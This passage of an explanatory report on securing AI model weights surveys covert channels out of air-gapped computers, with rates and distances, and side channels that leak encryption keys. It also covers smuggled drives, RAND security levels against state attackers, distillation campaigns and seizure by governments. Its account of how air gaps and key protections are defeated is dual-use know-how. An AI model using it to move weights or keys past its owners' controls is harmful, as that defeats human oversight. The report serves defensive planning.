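| Heat from the processor | 8 bits an hour | Within 40 cm | 32 hours | 110 million years |
| Fan noise | 900 bits an hour | Within 8 m | 17 minutes | 1 million years |
| USB mouse switching on and off | 1 bit per second | In sight of the mouse | 4 minutes | 250,000 years |
| Magnetic field of the processor | 5 bits per second | Phone near the computer | 51 seconds | 51,000 years |
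| Sound from the power supply | 50 bits per second | Within 5 m | 5 seconds | 5,100 years |
| Radio waves from the graphics card | 400 bits per second | Within 7 m | 0.6 seconds | 630 years |
| Radio waves from memory chips | 1,000 bits per second | Within a few metres | 0.26 seconds | 250 years |
| Current in the power wiring | 1,000 bits per second | Attached to the wiring | 0.26 seconds | 250 years |
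| Light on a disk drive | 4,000 bits per second | In sight of the light | 0.06 seconds | 63 years |
| Laser aimed at a status light | 100,000 bits per second | 25 m away, in sight of the light | 0.003 seconds | 2.5 years |

These results come from laboratory tests under favourable conditions. Park and colleagues assume that the malware is already on the computer and that nothing interferes with the signal. The highest rate may also not hold at the greatest distance. BleepingComputer, a technology news site, reported that medium-speed transmissions from the memory chips worked up to 4.5 metres away and slow ones up to 7 metres. Above 5,000 bits per second, the signal was too weak compared with the background noise.

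The receiver matters as well. A light sensor can read a disk drive's light at 4,000 bits per second (Guri, *LED-it-GO*, 2017), but a phone camera can read only about 120. When Choi and colleagues tried to pick up radio waves from their USB switching, their antenna was touching the USB cable. With an iPhone as the receiver, a person had to watch its charging symbol. Their method needs administrator rights on the computer and can set off notifications or interrupt the mouse, so somebody might notice it.

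Published rates for the same channel can differ widely. Guri's *xLED* (2017) gives 4,800 bits per second for radio waves from a computer's USB data wires, while Choi and colleagues give 160–640 and Park and colleagues give 128. The table is therefore a better guide to orders of magnitude than to precise rank.

The tests mostly used ordinary PCs and office equipment. An AI data centre has thousands of loud, high-power servers close together, which would probably drown out some of these signals. Some channels also need hardware that an AI server may not have, such as a screen or a drive with moving parts.

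### What a slow channel can carry

At 1,000 bits per second, sending out the one-terabyte model would take about 250 years, while sending a 256-bit encryption key would take about a quarter of a second. If the thief shrinks the model to 100 GB, the transfer would still take about 25 years, which is far too long for most purposes.

The fastest channels are more worrying. At the laser's 100,000 bits per second, the 100 GB version would take about three months to send. Radio signals from computer memory reached 300,000 bits per second in another experiment, and at that rate it would take about a month. These rates are for one computer, and several could transmit at once if the receiver could tell their signals apart. An owner can't assume that every covert channel is too slow for a model, and has to block the fast ones, for example by using a room without windows to stop a laser from outside.

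Blocking the laser also prevents an attacker from using it to send commands to malware on the device. Kühnapfel and colleagues could send data in at 18,200 bits per second, which is plenty for giving new instructions to malware that had been working from fixed ones.

The slower channels mainly threaten small secrets, such as passwords and encryption keys. Choi and colleagues describe their channel as suited to short, valuable secrets rather than bulk data. A ten-page description of a training technique, at about 30 kilobytes, would take four minutes to send at 1,000 bits per second and nearly three days at 1 bit per second. A 100 MB add-on to a public model would take about nine days at the higher rate.

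There is little evidence that thieves use these channels. The real attacks ESET studied used only USB drives, and RAND also says data typically leaves air-gapped networks that way. But USB drives were available at those sites and could carry far more data. An attacker would have more reason to try radio or sound at a site that had removed its USB ports. A receiver that only listens also leaves no trace on the network.

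### Stealing the encrypted weights and the key separately

An attacker could steal the encrypted weights separately and use a covert channel only for the key. The encrypted file may be easier to get than the key, because owners rely on encryption to protect weights that leave a guarded room. The attacker might rob a courier carrying one of the encrypted drives that the draft SL5 Standard requires for large transfers, or find an encrypted backup on a less protected server.

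Several things have to be true for this to work:

- The thief has a complete encrypted copy, or at least enough of it to be useful.
- The stolen key opens that particular copy. If the owner uses a new key for every drive, a key taken from the main server won't open a drive stolen from a courier.
- The malware can read the key itself. Permission to use the key inside a protected device isn't enough.
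- The key arrives without errors. With a 1% chance of error per bit, all 256 bits would arrive correctly only about 8% of the time, but the malware can send the key repeatedly until the thief can correct the mistakes.

The two thefts can be years apart, and either can come first. Changing the key on the owner's servers doesn't protect a copy the thief already has, because the old key still opens it. The owner can make the stolen copy useless by destroying every copy of the old key before the thief gets one. This is easier under RAND's SL5 rule that nobody may keep a spare key or any other means of recovering one. But if the owner loses a key by accident, the data it protects is lost too.

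The best defence is to keep the key inside hardware that uses it without releasing it, as an HSM does. At SL4, RAND wants a protected part of the chip to generate the key for the weights and hold the only copy. The chip would run only approved code, which could return the model's answers but not the key or the weights. Malware that had taken over the server could make the chip run the model, but it would have no 256-bit key to transmit and would again have to send hundreds of gigabytes.

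Moving a model complicates this, because the chips at the new site also need the key to decrypt it. If an employee copies the key onto a second drive or types in a password, malware at either end can steal it. Thiergart and colleagues want manufacturers to build an identity into each AI chip's hardware, so that the chip can prove it is genuine and runs approved software before anyone sends it sensitive data. The sending site could then encrypt the key so that only the intended chip could decrypt it.

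For keys that people control, the draft suggests splitting the secret so that no one person holds all of it. This protects against a recruited employee, but if a server has to combine the parts in ordinary memory, malware on that server can still read the whole secret.

### Side channels and shielding

A device that never releases its key may still reveal it through the power it uses. This is a side channel, an unintended leak from which an attacker can infer a secret. The attacker measures what the equipment gives off during normal work and may not need malware, whereas a covert channel uses malware to create the signal deliberately.

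A simple version of RSA, a widely used encryption method, goes through the secret key one bit at a time. It squares a number for every bit and does an extra multiplication when the bit is 1. The multiplication takes time and power, so a recording of the chip's power use can reveal the key. Sound and radio waves can reveal it in a similar way.

RAND cites researchers who extracted decryption keys from outside a room with $3,000 of equipment. Others found a flaw in Apple's processors that let them extract secret keys. A 2023 study found that a phone's microphone could, in some circumstances, pick up enough of the sound of typing to identify passwords with high probability. An attacker may therefore be able to get a model's decryption key without breaking into the computer that stores it.

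Extracting the weights is much harder. According to RAND, many consider it infeasible to leak all of a model's weights directly through a side channel, because the weights are so large and these channels carry so little data. An attacker who could infer 1,000 weights a second without error would need about 32 years for a trillion-parameter model. An attacker stealing a key can also average out the noise over many measurements, because the chip reuses the same short key, whereas that model has a trillion different numbers to recover.

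RAND's experts didn't all share that judgement, and side channels were among the attacks they disagreed about most. RAND also thinks AI chips are more vulnerable than older kinds of hardware because they are relatively new. They may leak information about the weights through their temperature, sound, power use or shared resources. But partial information about some weights is much less useful than a working model, so for now side channels probably endanger the keys more than the weights.

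TEMPEST is the US government's term for spying on such leaks and for the protections against it. US officials knew about the problem by the Second World War, but according to RAND, no unclassified paper discussed it until 1985. Published research is therefore a poor guide to what states can do.

At SL4, RAND asks only for protection against the simplest of these attacks. The computers that hold the weights must not share a room with untrusted devices, be visible through a window or stand near a thin wall bordering an untrusted space. Staff also remove cameras, speakers, audio boards, Wi-Fi modules and antennas. At SL5, the connections of a device outside the isolated network add noise and delays to make measurements harder, and the model's running time must not depend on the values of its weights.

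Thiergart and colleagues propose stricter rules for the building. Their draft requires shielding against radio waves, walls that muffle sound, and equipment that smooths the power supply so that nobody outside can read the workload from the power line. It bans windows unless safety rules require them, in which case they can't open and must have shielding. The racks that hold the weights also need shielded enclosures, but the draft doesn't specify how strong that shielding should be.

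These measures would block or weaken most of the signals in the table, but low-frequency magnetic fields pass through the metal enclosures that stop radio waves, as Park and colleagues point out. At 5 bits per second, sending a key this way would take less than a minute. The receiver in that case was a phone near the computer, so keeping phones out may help more than adding metal. Shielding also has to cover every opening for power and cooling, and an AI data centre needs a great deal of both.

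### Carrying the weights out

A pocket-sized drive or a fingernail-sized memory card can hold the whole one-terabyte model. If the drive writes one gigabyte a second, copying the model takes about 17 minutes. An attacker who can't use the network is therefore more likely to get the weights out by having someone carry out a drive than by transmitting them through sound or radio.

Large amounts of data have often left organisations on physical devices. In one case RAND describes, a laptop stolen from an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs held personal records of 17.5 million veterans and serving troops. An unencrypted USB stick that a Heathrow Airport employee dropped in the street in 2017 contained the airport's security plans. Robbers at a Chicago data centre incapacitated the guard and took server equipment in the fourth break-in there in two years. Almost 12% of more than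 20,000 publicly reported US data breaches had some physical element, though the source may define "physical" differently from RAND.

None of these cases involved model weights or an air-gapped site with strict rules, so they are better evidence of how easily a device can leave a building than of how well guards can stop it from leaving.

A device ban addresses both copying and covert channels, because a phone can store data and receive signals. At SL4, RAND bans phones, laptops, USB sticks and other digital devices in or near the area that holds the weights. In *COVID-bit* (2022), Guri used an ordinary smartphone to receive signals from a computer's power supply, and the paper's title recommends a distance of at least two metres, which is a good reason to include the surrounding area in the ban.

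Partial bans are much weaker. According to Park and colleagues, institutions with isolated networks typically allow phones if the camera and Wi-Fi are off, but the phone's microphone and magnetic sensor can still work as receivers. *SmartAttack* (2025) uses a smartwatch as the receiver, so the ban has to cover wearable devices too. RAND expects it may become harder over time to ensure nobody is carrying digital technology. The site also needs shielding, because a ban inside the building doesn't prevent someone from using a receiver on the other side of the wall.

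Low-capacity media limit how much someone can steal through the approved process. Under RAND's SL5 rule, one disc can hold at most 1% of the weights' size, so the 1 TB file would need 100 discs, and the thief's 100 GB version would need only ten. Small discs make each theft less valuable and give reviewers more chances to notice a pattern, but they don't limit how much someone can copy to a smuggled drive.

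They also don't restrict the drives already inside the servers. An employee could remove one and report it as faulty, or take it from a pile waiting for destruction. The owner therefore has to track every drive from its arrival until someone has watched it being destroyed. RAND notes that several companies have failed to destroy data on hard drives they threw away.

Searches at the exit are more likely to find a server drive than a tiny memory card. Searching every employee thoroughly enough to find a card would be slow and intrusive, and missing one card could be enough to lose the model. It is probably more effective to remove the ports a card could plug into and prevent anyone from reading the whole weights file. Guards can then concentrate on searching for larger objects and on people who have been close to the hardware.

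Supervised access stops one person from secretly opening a server, as long as the colleague watching can tell a normal repair from the removal of a working drive. Thiergart and colleagues also require a small chamber with two interlocking doors at every entrance and exit, which stops people from following someone else through.

Guards may arrive too late if an intruder breaks in. The draft requires a response to an alarm within five minutes where staff keep protected material in the open, and within 15 minutes where it is in approved locked containers. At one gigabyte a second, an intruder could copy 300 GB in five minutes, which is less than a third of the full model but three times the size of the 100 GB version. An intruder could also pull a drive out of a server, which might take only seconds.

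If the drive is encrypted and its key exists only inside a chip, the thieves have to take the chip as well. Thiergart and colleagues suggest erasing the chip's secrets as one possible response when it detects tampering. If the chip doesn't do this, the thieves can work on it in their own laboratory for as long as they like. RAND lists drilling, acid, freezing, electromagnetic probes and lasers among the known ways to get past such protections. It thinks that probably only large organisations that carry out many physical attacks develop this expertise, but that skilled state attackers are capable of such attacks.

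## Whether any air gap can stop the most resourceful states

Attackers have got into air-gapped networks and taken data out of them. It is less clear whether an owner with much stricter rules could stop an OC5 operation, which may have 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion. Some of the experts RAND interviewed believed that no system could seriously hinder one. The case for their view rests on four premises:

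1. A useful system has to exchange things with the outside world.
2. Attackers can abuse every such exchange.
3. An OC5 operation can try many of them for years.
4. Defences fail together more often than their designers assume.

If all four are true, one of the attempts will probably succeed eventually.

### Testing the premises

Staff, spare parts and software have to enter an isolated site, and someone has to take the model's answers out for it to be useful. But the owner can choose how much goes in and out. A site that only runs one finished model needs fewer deliveries than one that keeps training new ones. According to Nevo, no existing facility or security plan can both make full use of the most advanced AI systems and defend them against top-priority state operations. That leaves open whether an owner who used the systems much less could defend them better.

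Attackers can probably abuse almost any exchange to get in. Besides bribery and tampered equipment, RAND scored extortion, getting an agent hired, using leverage over the company, and gaining access with the company's approval. All four score 5 for the most resourceful states (OC5), meaning more than an 80% chance of success against an average technology company. For a standard state operation (OC4), getting an agent hired scores 3, or 40–60%.

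The premise is weaker for getting the weights out. A disc that holds 5 GB can't carry a 500 GB file, whatever software flaws the attacker knows about. The attacker has to find an exchange with more capacity, such as a courier's drive, or steal something small that is as useful as the file, such as the key to an encrypted copy.

States have the resources to keep trying. RAND reports that the US Department of Defense allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020, plus $2.6 billion for training. The director of the FBI implied in 2023 that China had more than 175,000 hackers. But a single $1 billion operation would use more than a quarter of that $3.7 billion, and RAND says even the most advanced states run such operations infrequently. A company would face one only if its model were among a state's few highest priorities, which is a reasonable assumption for the developer of the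 world's best model.

Each attempt also risks exposing a zero-day that the state might otherwise use against other targets, or an agent who may have taken years to place. A state would therefore probably ration its attempts. But many attempts may go unnoticed, since RAND says that most advanced, persistent attackers operate for years before anyone discovers them.

### Independent layers and shared failures

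RAND's main answer to strong attackers is to require two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The premise that defences fail together challenges this approach. RAND counts layers as independent if experts believe each would remain secure even after an attacker had completely defeated all the others. Testers attack each layer separately, and if one fails, the owner must treat the whole system's security as having failed, even if the other layers would have stopped a real attack.

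If an attacker has a 50% chance of beating each layer, the chance of beating all *n* layers is 0.5^*n*, which is 25% for two layers, 6% for four and 0.4% for eight.

This calculation requires more than RAND's definition does. Two layers can each be able to stand alone and still fail together, for instance because the same administrator configures both or the same company made the chips for both. Suppose there is also a 5% chance of a shared failure that defeats every layer at once:

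chance of success = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5^*n*

The table shows the results for one attempt and for ten. A permanent flaw is either present from the start or not, so repeating the attack doesn't make the flaw more likely, but a recurring risk gives the attacker a new 5% chance on each attempt.

| Layers | One attempt, no shared failure | One attempt, 5% shared failure | Ten attempts, no shared failure | Ten attempts, permanent flaw | Ten attempts, recurring risk |
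|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (SL3) | 25% | 29% | 94% | 95% | 97% |
| 4 (SL4) | 6% | 11% | 48% | 50% | 69% |
| 8 (SL5) | 0.4% | 5.4% | 3.8% | 8.6% | 42% |

The 50% and 5% are illustrations, since nobody has published measurements for a real AI site, but they show how much shared failures matter. With eight layers, a 5% risk of a shared failure makes a single attempt about 14 times as likely to succeed. Doubling the layers to 16 would reduce the chance of success only from 5.4% to 5.0%, while halving the risk of a shared failure would reduce it to 2.9%.

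Recurring risks are the most dangerous over many attempts. For example, a manager might waive the rules during any emergency, and an attacker can keep causing emergencies. A backdoor in every chip at the site, by contrast, would be a permanent flaw.

Layers of defense also have to be counted separately for each route to the weights. RAND warns that strong protection against malicious code doesn't make up for weak protection against physical access or recruited staff. If a site has eight layers against malware but only two between a repair technician and the drives, an attacker who can recruit the technician has to defeat only those two layers.

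Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend several measures to protect research ideas that would also make shared failures less likely when protecting weights. One is to buy equipment for different parts of the organisation through separate channels, in case a state has compromised only some suppliers. Another is to make staff take holidays and rotate duties, so that their replacements might notice anything irregular. At the highest level, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive areas. This limits what one employee recruited by a state can reach, but makes it harder to run a company whose engineers need to understand the whole system.

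### Why experts disagree about OC5

Some of the experts RAND interviewed believed that SL3 is already enough against everyone, which would make an air gap an unnecessary expense. Others believed that nothing can seriously hinder OC5. In that case, an air gap may still be worth having against weaker attackers, but not against the few states it is mainly meant for.

RAND describes the disagreements about SL4 and SL5 as deeper and more conceptual than those about lower levels. The most controversial measures were those that would most harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. The experts agreed more about which measures belonged at each level than about which ones contributed most to security, so an owner who can't implement all the SL5 measures gets little guidance on which to omit.

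Professional background may explain some of the disagreement. In research by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, some experts from traditional cybersecurity questioned whether advanced physical protections were necessary or worth the cost, while experts from the intelligence community mostly considered them essential against states.

The intelligence experts probably know of more secret operations, and RAND cites this secrecy as one reason its scores may be too low. But secrecy also hides failed operations, so the public can't count how often an air gap made a state give up. Public evidence therefore can't settle whether the most pessimistic experts are right.

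RAND's definition of SL5 falls between the two extremes, since it covers systems that could "plausibly" stop "most" top-priority state operations. A system that stops most operations can still face considerable risk. If an SL5 site would stop four out of five such operations, and three states each tried once, there would be a 49% chance that at least one succeeded.

The four premises therefore support the conclusion that no owner can guarantee the safety of weights against OC5, but not the stronger claim that defences make no difference. Even with a recurring risk of shared failure, increasing the number of layers from two to eight cuts the attacker's chance of success over ten attempts from 97% to 42%.

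### Delay, detection and deterrence

An owner who can't rule out a theft may still be able to delay it until the model has lost much of its value. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. If that trend continues, the computing power needed to match a model after *t* months is:

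share of the original = 0.5^(*t*/8)

At RAND's SL5 limit of 50 GB a month, copying the full one-terabyte model takes 20 months. By then, better algorithms would have cut the computing power needed to train an equally good model to about 18% of the original. A state that knew those algorithms and had enough chips might find training its own model easier than continuing the theft.

Delay is less useful if the thief wants the model for something that newer models don't make obsolete, such as help with designing a biological weapon. Delay helps only if the copying itself is slow. An attacker may spend three years recruiting a technician who then takes a single afternoon to carry a drive out of the building, and the model on it may be the company's newest.

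Detection gives the owner a chance to end the operation before it succeeds. With eight layers and a recurring risk of shared failure, the attacker in the table has a 42% chance of success over ten attempts. If defenders notice one failed attempt in five, and each discovery ends the operation, the chance falls to 21%. If they notice half, it falls to 10%.

RAND recommends honeypots, which are decoys that raise an alarm when someone touches them, though it notes that many experts believe they are ineffective. For example, the owner could put a fake copy of the weights on a poorly secured server that no employee has access to. An attacker who has recruited someone on the security team may know which copy is fake, so RAND recommends keeping most employees from knowing what honeypots are in use.

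Detection fails if it comes too late, or if the attacker has taken over the systems meant to raise the alarm. It also helps less if the owner can't work out how the attacker got in, because removing one piece of malware won't stop an attacker who also has an agent on the staff.

Higher costs may deter a state from attempting a theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an analysts' estimate that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had spent around $1.6 billion on servers in total. A theft at the top of the OC5 budget would cost more than half as much, so a state that can buy enough chips might prefer to spend the money training its own models.

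But abandoning an operation would save a state less than the operation's full cost because, as RAND points out, states reuse the tools and access they develop. Cost is also a weak deterrent if the state can't buy enough chips to train a comparable model, or if it thinks the model would give it a decisive military advantage. The threat of retaliation won't deter a state that doesn't expect anyone to identify it.

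The attacker may also spend much less than the defender. Nevo estimates that building full-scale SL5 facilities in the United States would cost tens of billions of dollars. He recommends developing the tools first, without necessarily deploying them all, so that the country could raise its security quickly if models became important enough. That would save money and inconvenience for now, but it wouldn't prevent the theft of a model before anyone realised how important it was.

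### Copying a model's behaviour through its public service

A state that can't steal a model's weights may settle for a model that behaves similarly. It can use distillation, which means collecting large numbers of the original model's answers and training its own model on them. If the original model is available to the public, the state can collect those answers without breaking into the computers that hold the weights.

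Just Security reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. At 1,000 tokens per answer, those exchanges would total 16 billion tokens, or about 64 GB of text. Even at ten times the running cost that RAND cited in 2024, generating that text would cost about $800,000, less than a thousandth of the largest OC5 budget.

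The US government made similar accusations in April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes a White House memo accusing mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to avoid detection. The Chinese embassy called the claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI gave more detail in a September advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026). They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They say, for instance, that Moonshot AI used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi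 K3.

At least one detail in the advisory must be wrong. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until September 2025. The mistake doesn't undermine the general accusation, which fits what Anthropic had reported in February, but it is a reason not to rely on the advisory's exact dates.

According to the agencies, the companies send their requests through several cloud providers and resellers, and switch automatically when one route is blocked. They also use a grey market of intermediaries, called "transfer stations", to get around restrictions on customers' locations. The agencies recommend that AI companies look for suspicious patterns, such as new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and share their findings with one another. They also recommend subtly changing the answers given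 to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. But the advisory describes distillers testing the quality of answers to detect this, and changed answers could also harm honest customers who are wrongly suspected.

In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that the US government's plan to counter distillation would frighten China's AI laboratories. Distillation is evidently much cheaper and less risky than an OC5 operation, so a state interested mainly in commercial competition may have little reason to attack an air gap.

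A distilled model is a poorer substitute if the state wants everything the original model can do. It learns from the answers its developer managed to collect, and the original may refuse dangerous requests. Outsiders also cannot directly distil a model that only a company's staff can use, so keeping the best model behind an air gap blocks direct distillation too. They may still copy some of its abilities indirectly if the company uses it to train the models it sells.

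### Stealing the ideas behind a model

A state with its own computing power can also steal research ideas and use them to train a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that stolen weights are useful immediately, but a stolen idea can improve several generations of models. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to make the model more helpful. A rival that learned the technique before it was published could have used it to improve every large language model it trained.

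A thief also needs data and skilled engineers to use a stolen idea, so ideas are most attractive to states and large companies. A terrorist group would have more use for the weights, though it could sell a stolen idea to someone better equipped. An idea may stay valuable for years, or for only a few weeks if competitors soon discover it independently.

An air gap around the weights does little to protect ideas, which can leak through conversation. The experts consulted for the 2026 study thought it highly feasible, even for amateurs, to recruit or deceive people or to exploit careless staff. The study identifies 44 attack vectors for ideas, compared with RAND's 38 for weights, and notes that a valuable idea is not necessarily harder to steal than a trivial one.

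The study proposes five security levels for ideas, in addition to the levels for weights. At the highest level, researchers can work on the most sensitive ideas only in approved, isolated facilities. They face travel restrictions and may have to live on site. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues still think that isolating ideas completely would be extremely difficult and perhaps infeasible.

They accept that a company might reasonably choose SL4 for its weights but only SL2 for its ideas. A state with plenty of chips could then steal the ideas much more easily than the weights and use them to train its own model, though training would take time and money. The stronger protection for the weights would therefore mainly stop attackers who couldn't train a comparable model themselves.

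### When the state controls the site

RAND mostly assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal the weights in secret. But a government can also act openly against a data centre on its own territory. RAND warns that weights will be significantly harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for cyber or physical operations at home. Its list of attack vectors includes armed break-ins and military takeovers.

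An air gap does not stop a government from ordering the company to hand over the weights, or from seizing them by force if it lacks the legal authority to order this. Isolation might even make a seizure easier by concentrating the weights in a few known buildings. The government might not need to copy the weights, since it could make the staff run the model on site.

Tamper-resistant devices could stop soldiers from extracting the weights, but the soldiers might still be able to query the model on those devices. The company could destroy the decryption keys before the soldiers reached them, which would make the weights permanently unreadable under RAND's SL5 rule against spare keys. But the company would lose its own model if it had no copy elsewhere. The staff might also have only minutes to decide, and they might be breaking the law by destroying the keys.

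The company could instead design the devices to run only with regular approval from staff in another country. Arresting the local staff would then not be enough to keep the model running. But the other country's government could shut the model down by ordering the staff there to withhold approval.

Nevo proposes that the US government own the full-scale SL5 facilities and run them in partnership with companies, much like its national laboratories. This could give companies expertise and protection they can't get on their own. But the weights would sit in government buildings, so the arrangement would offer little protection if the US government itself tried to take them.

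A company that runs its models in several countries gives each host government similar power over the copies on its territory. If one of those governments might seize the weights, the surest protection is not to send a copy to that country.
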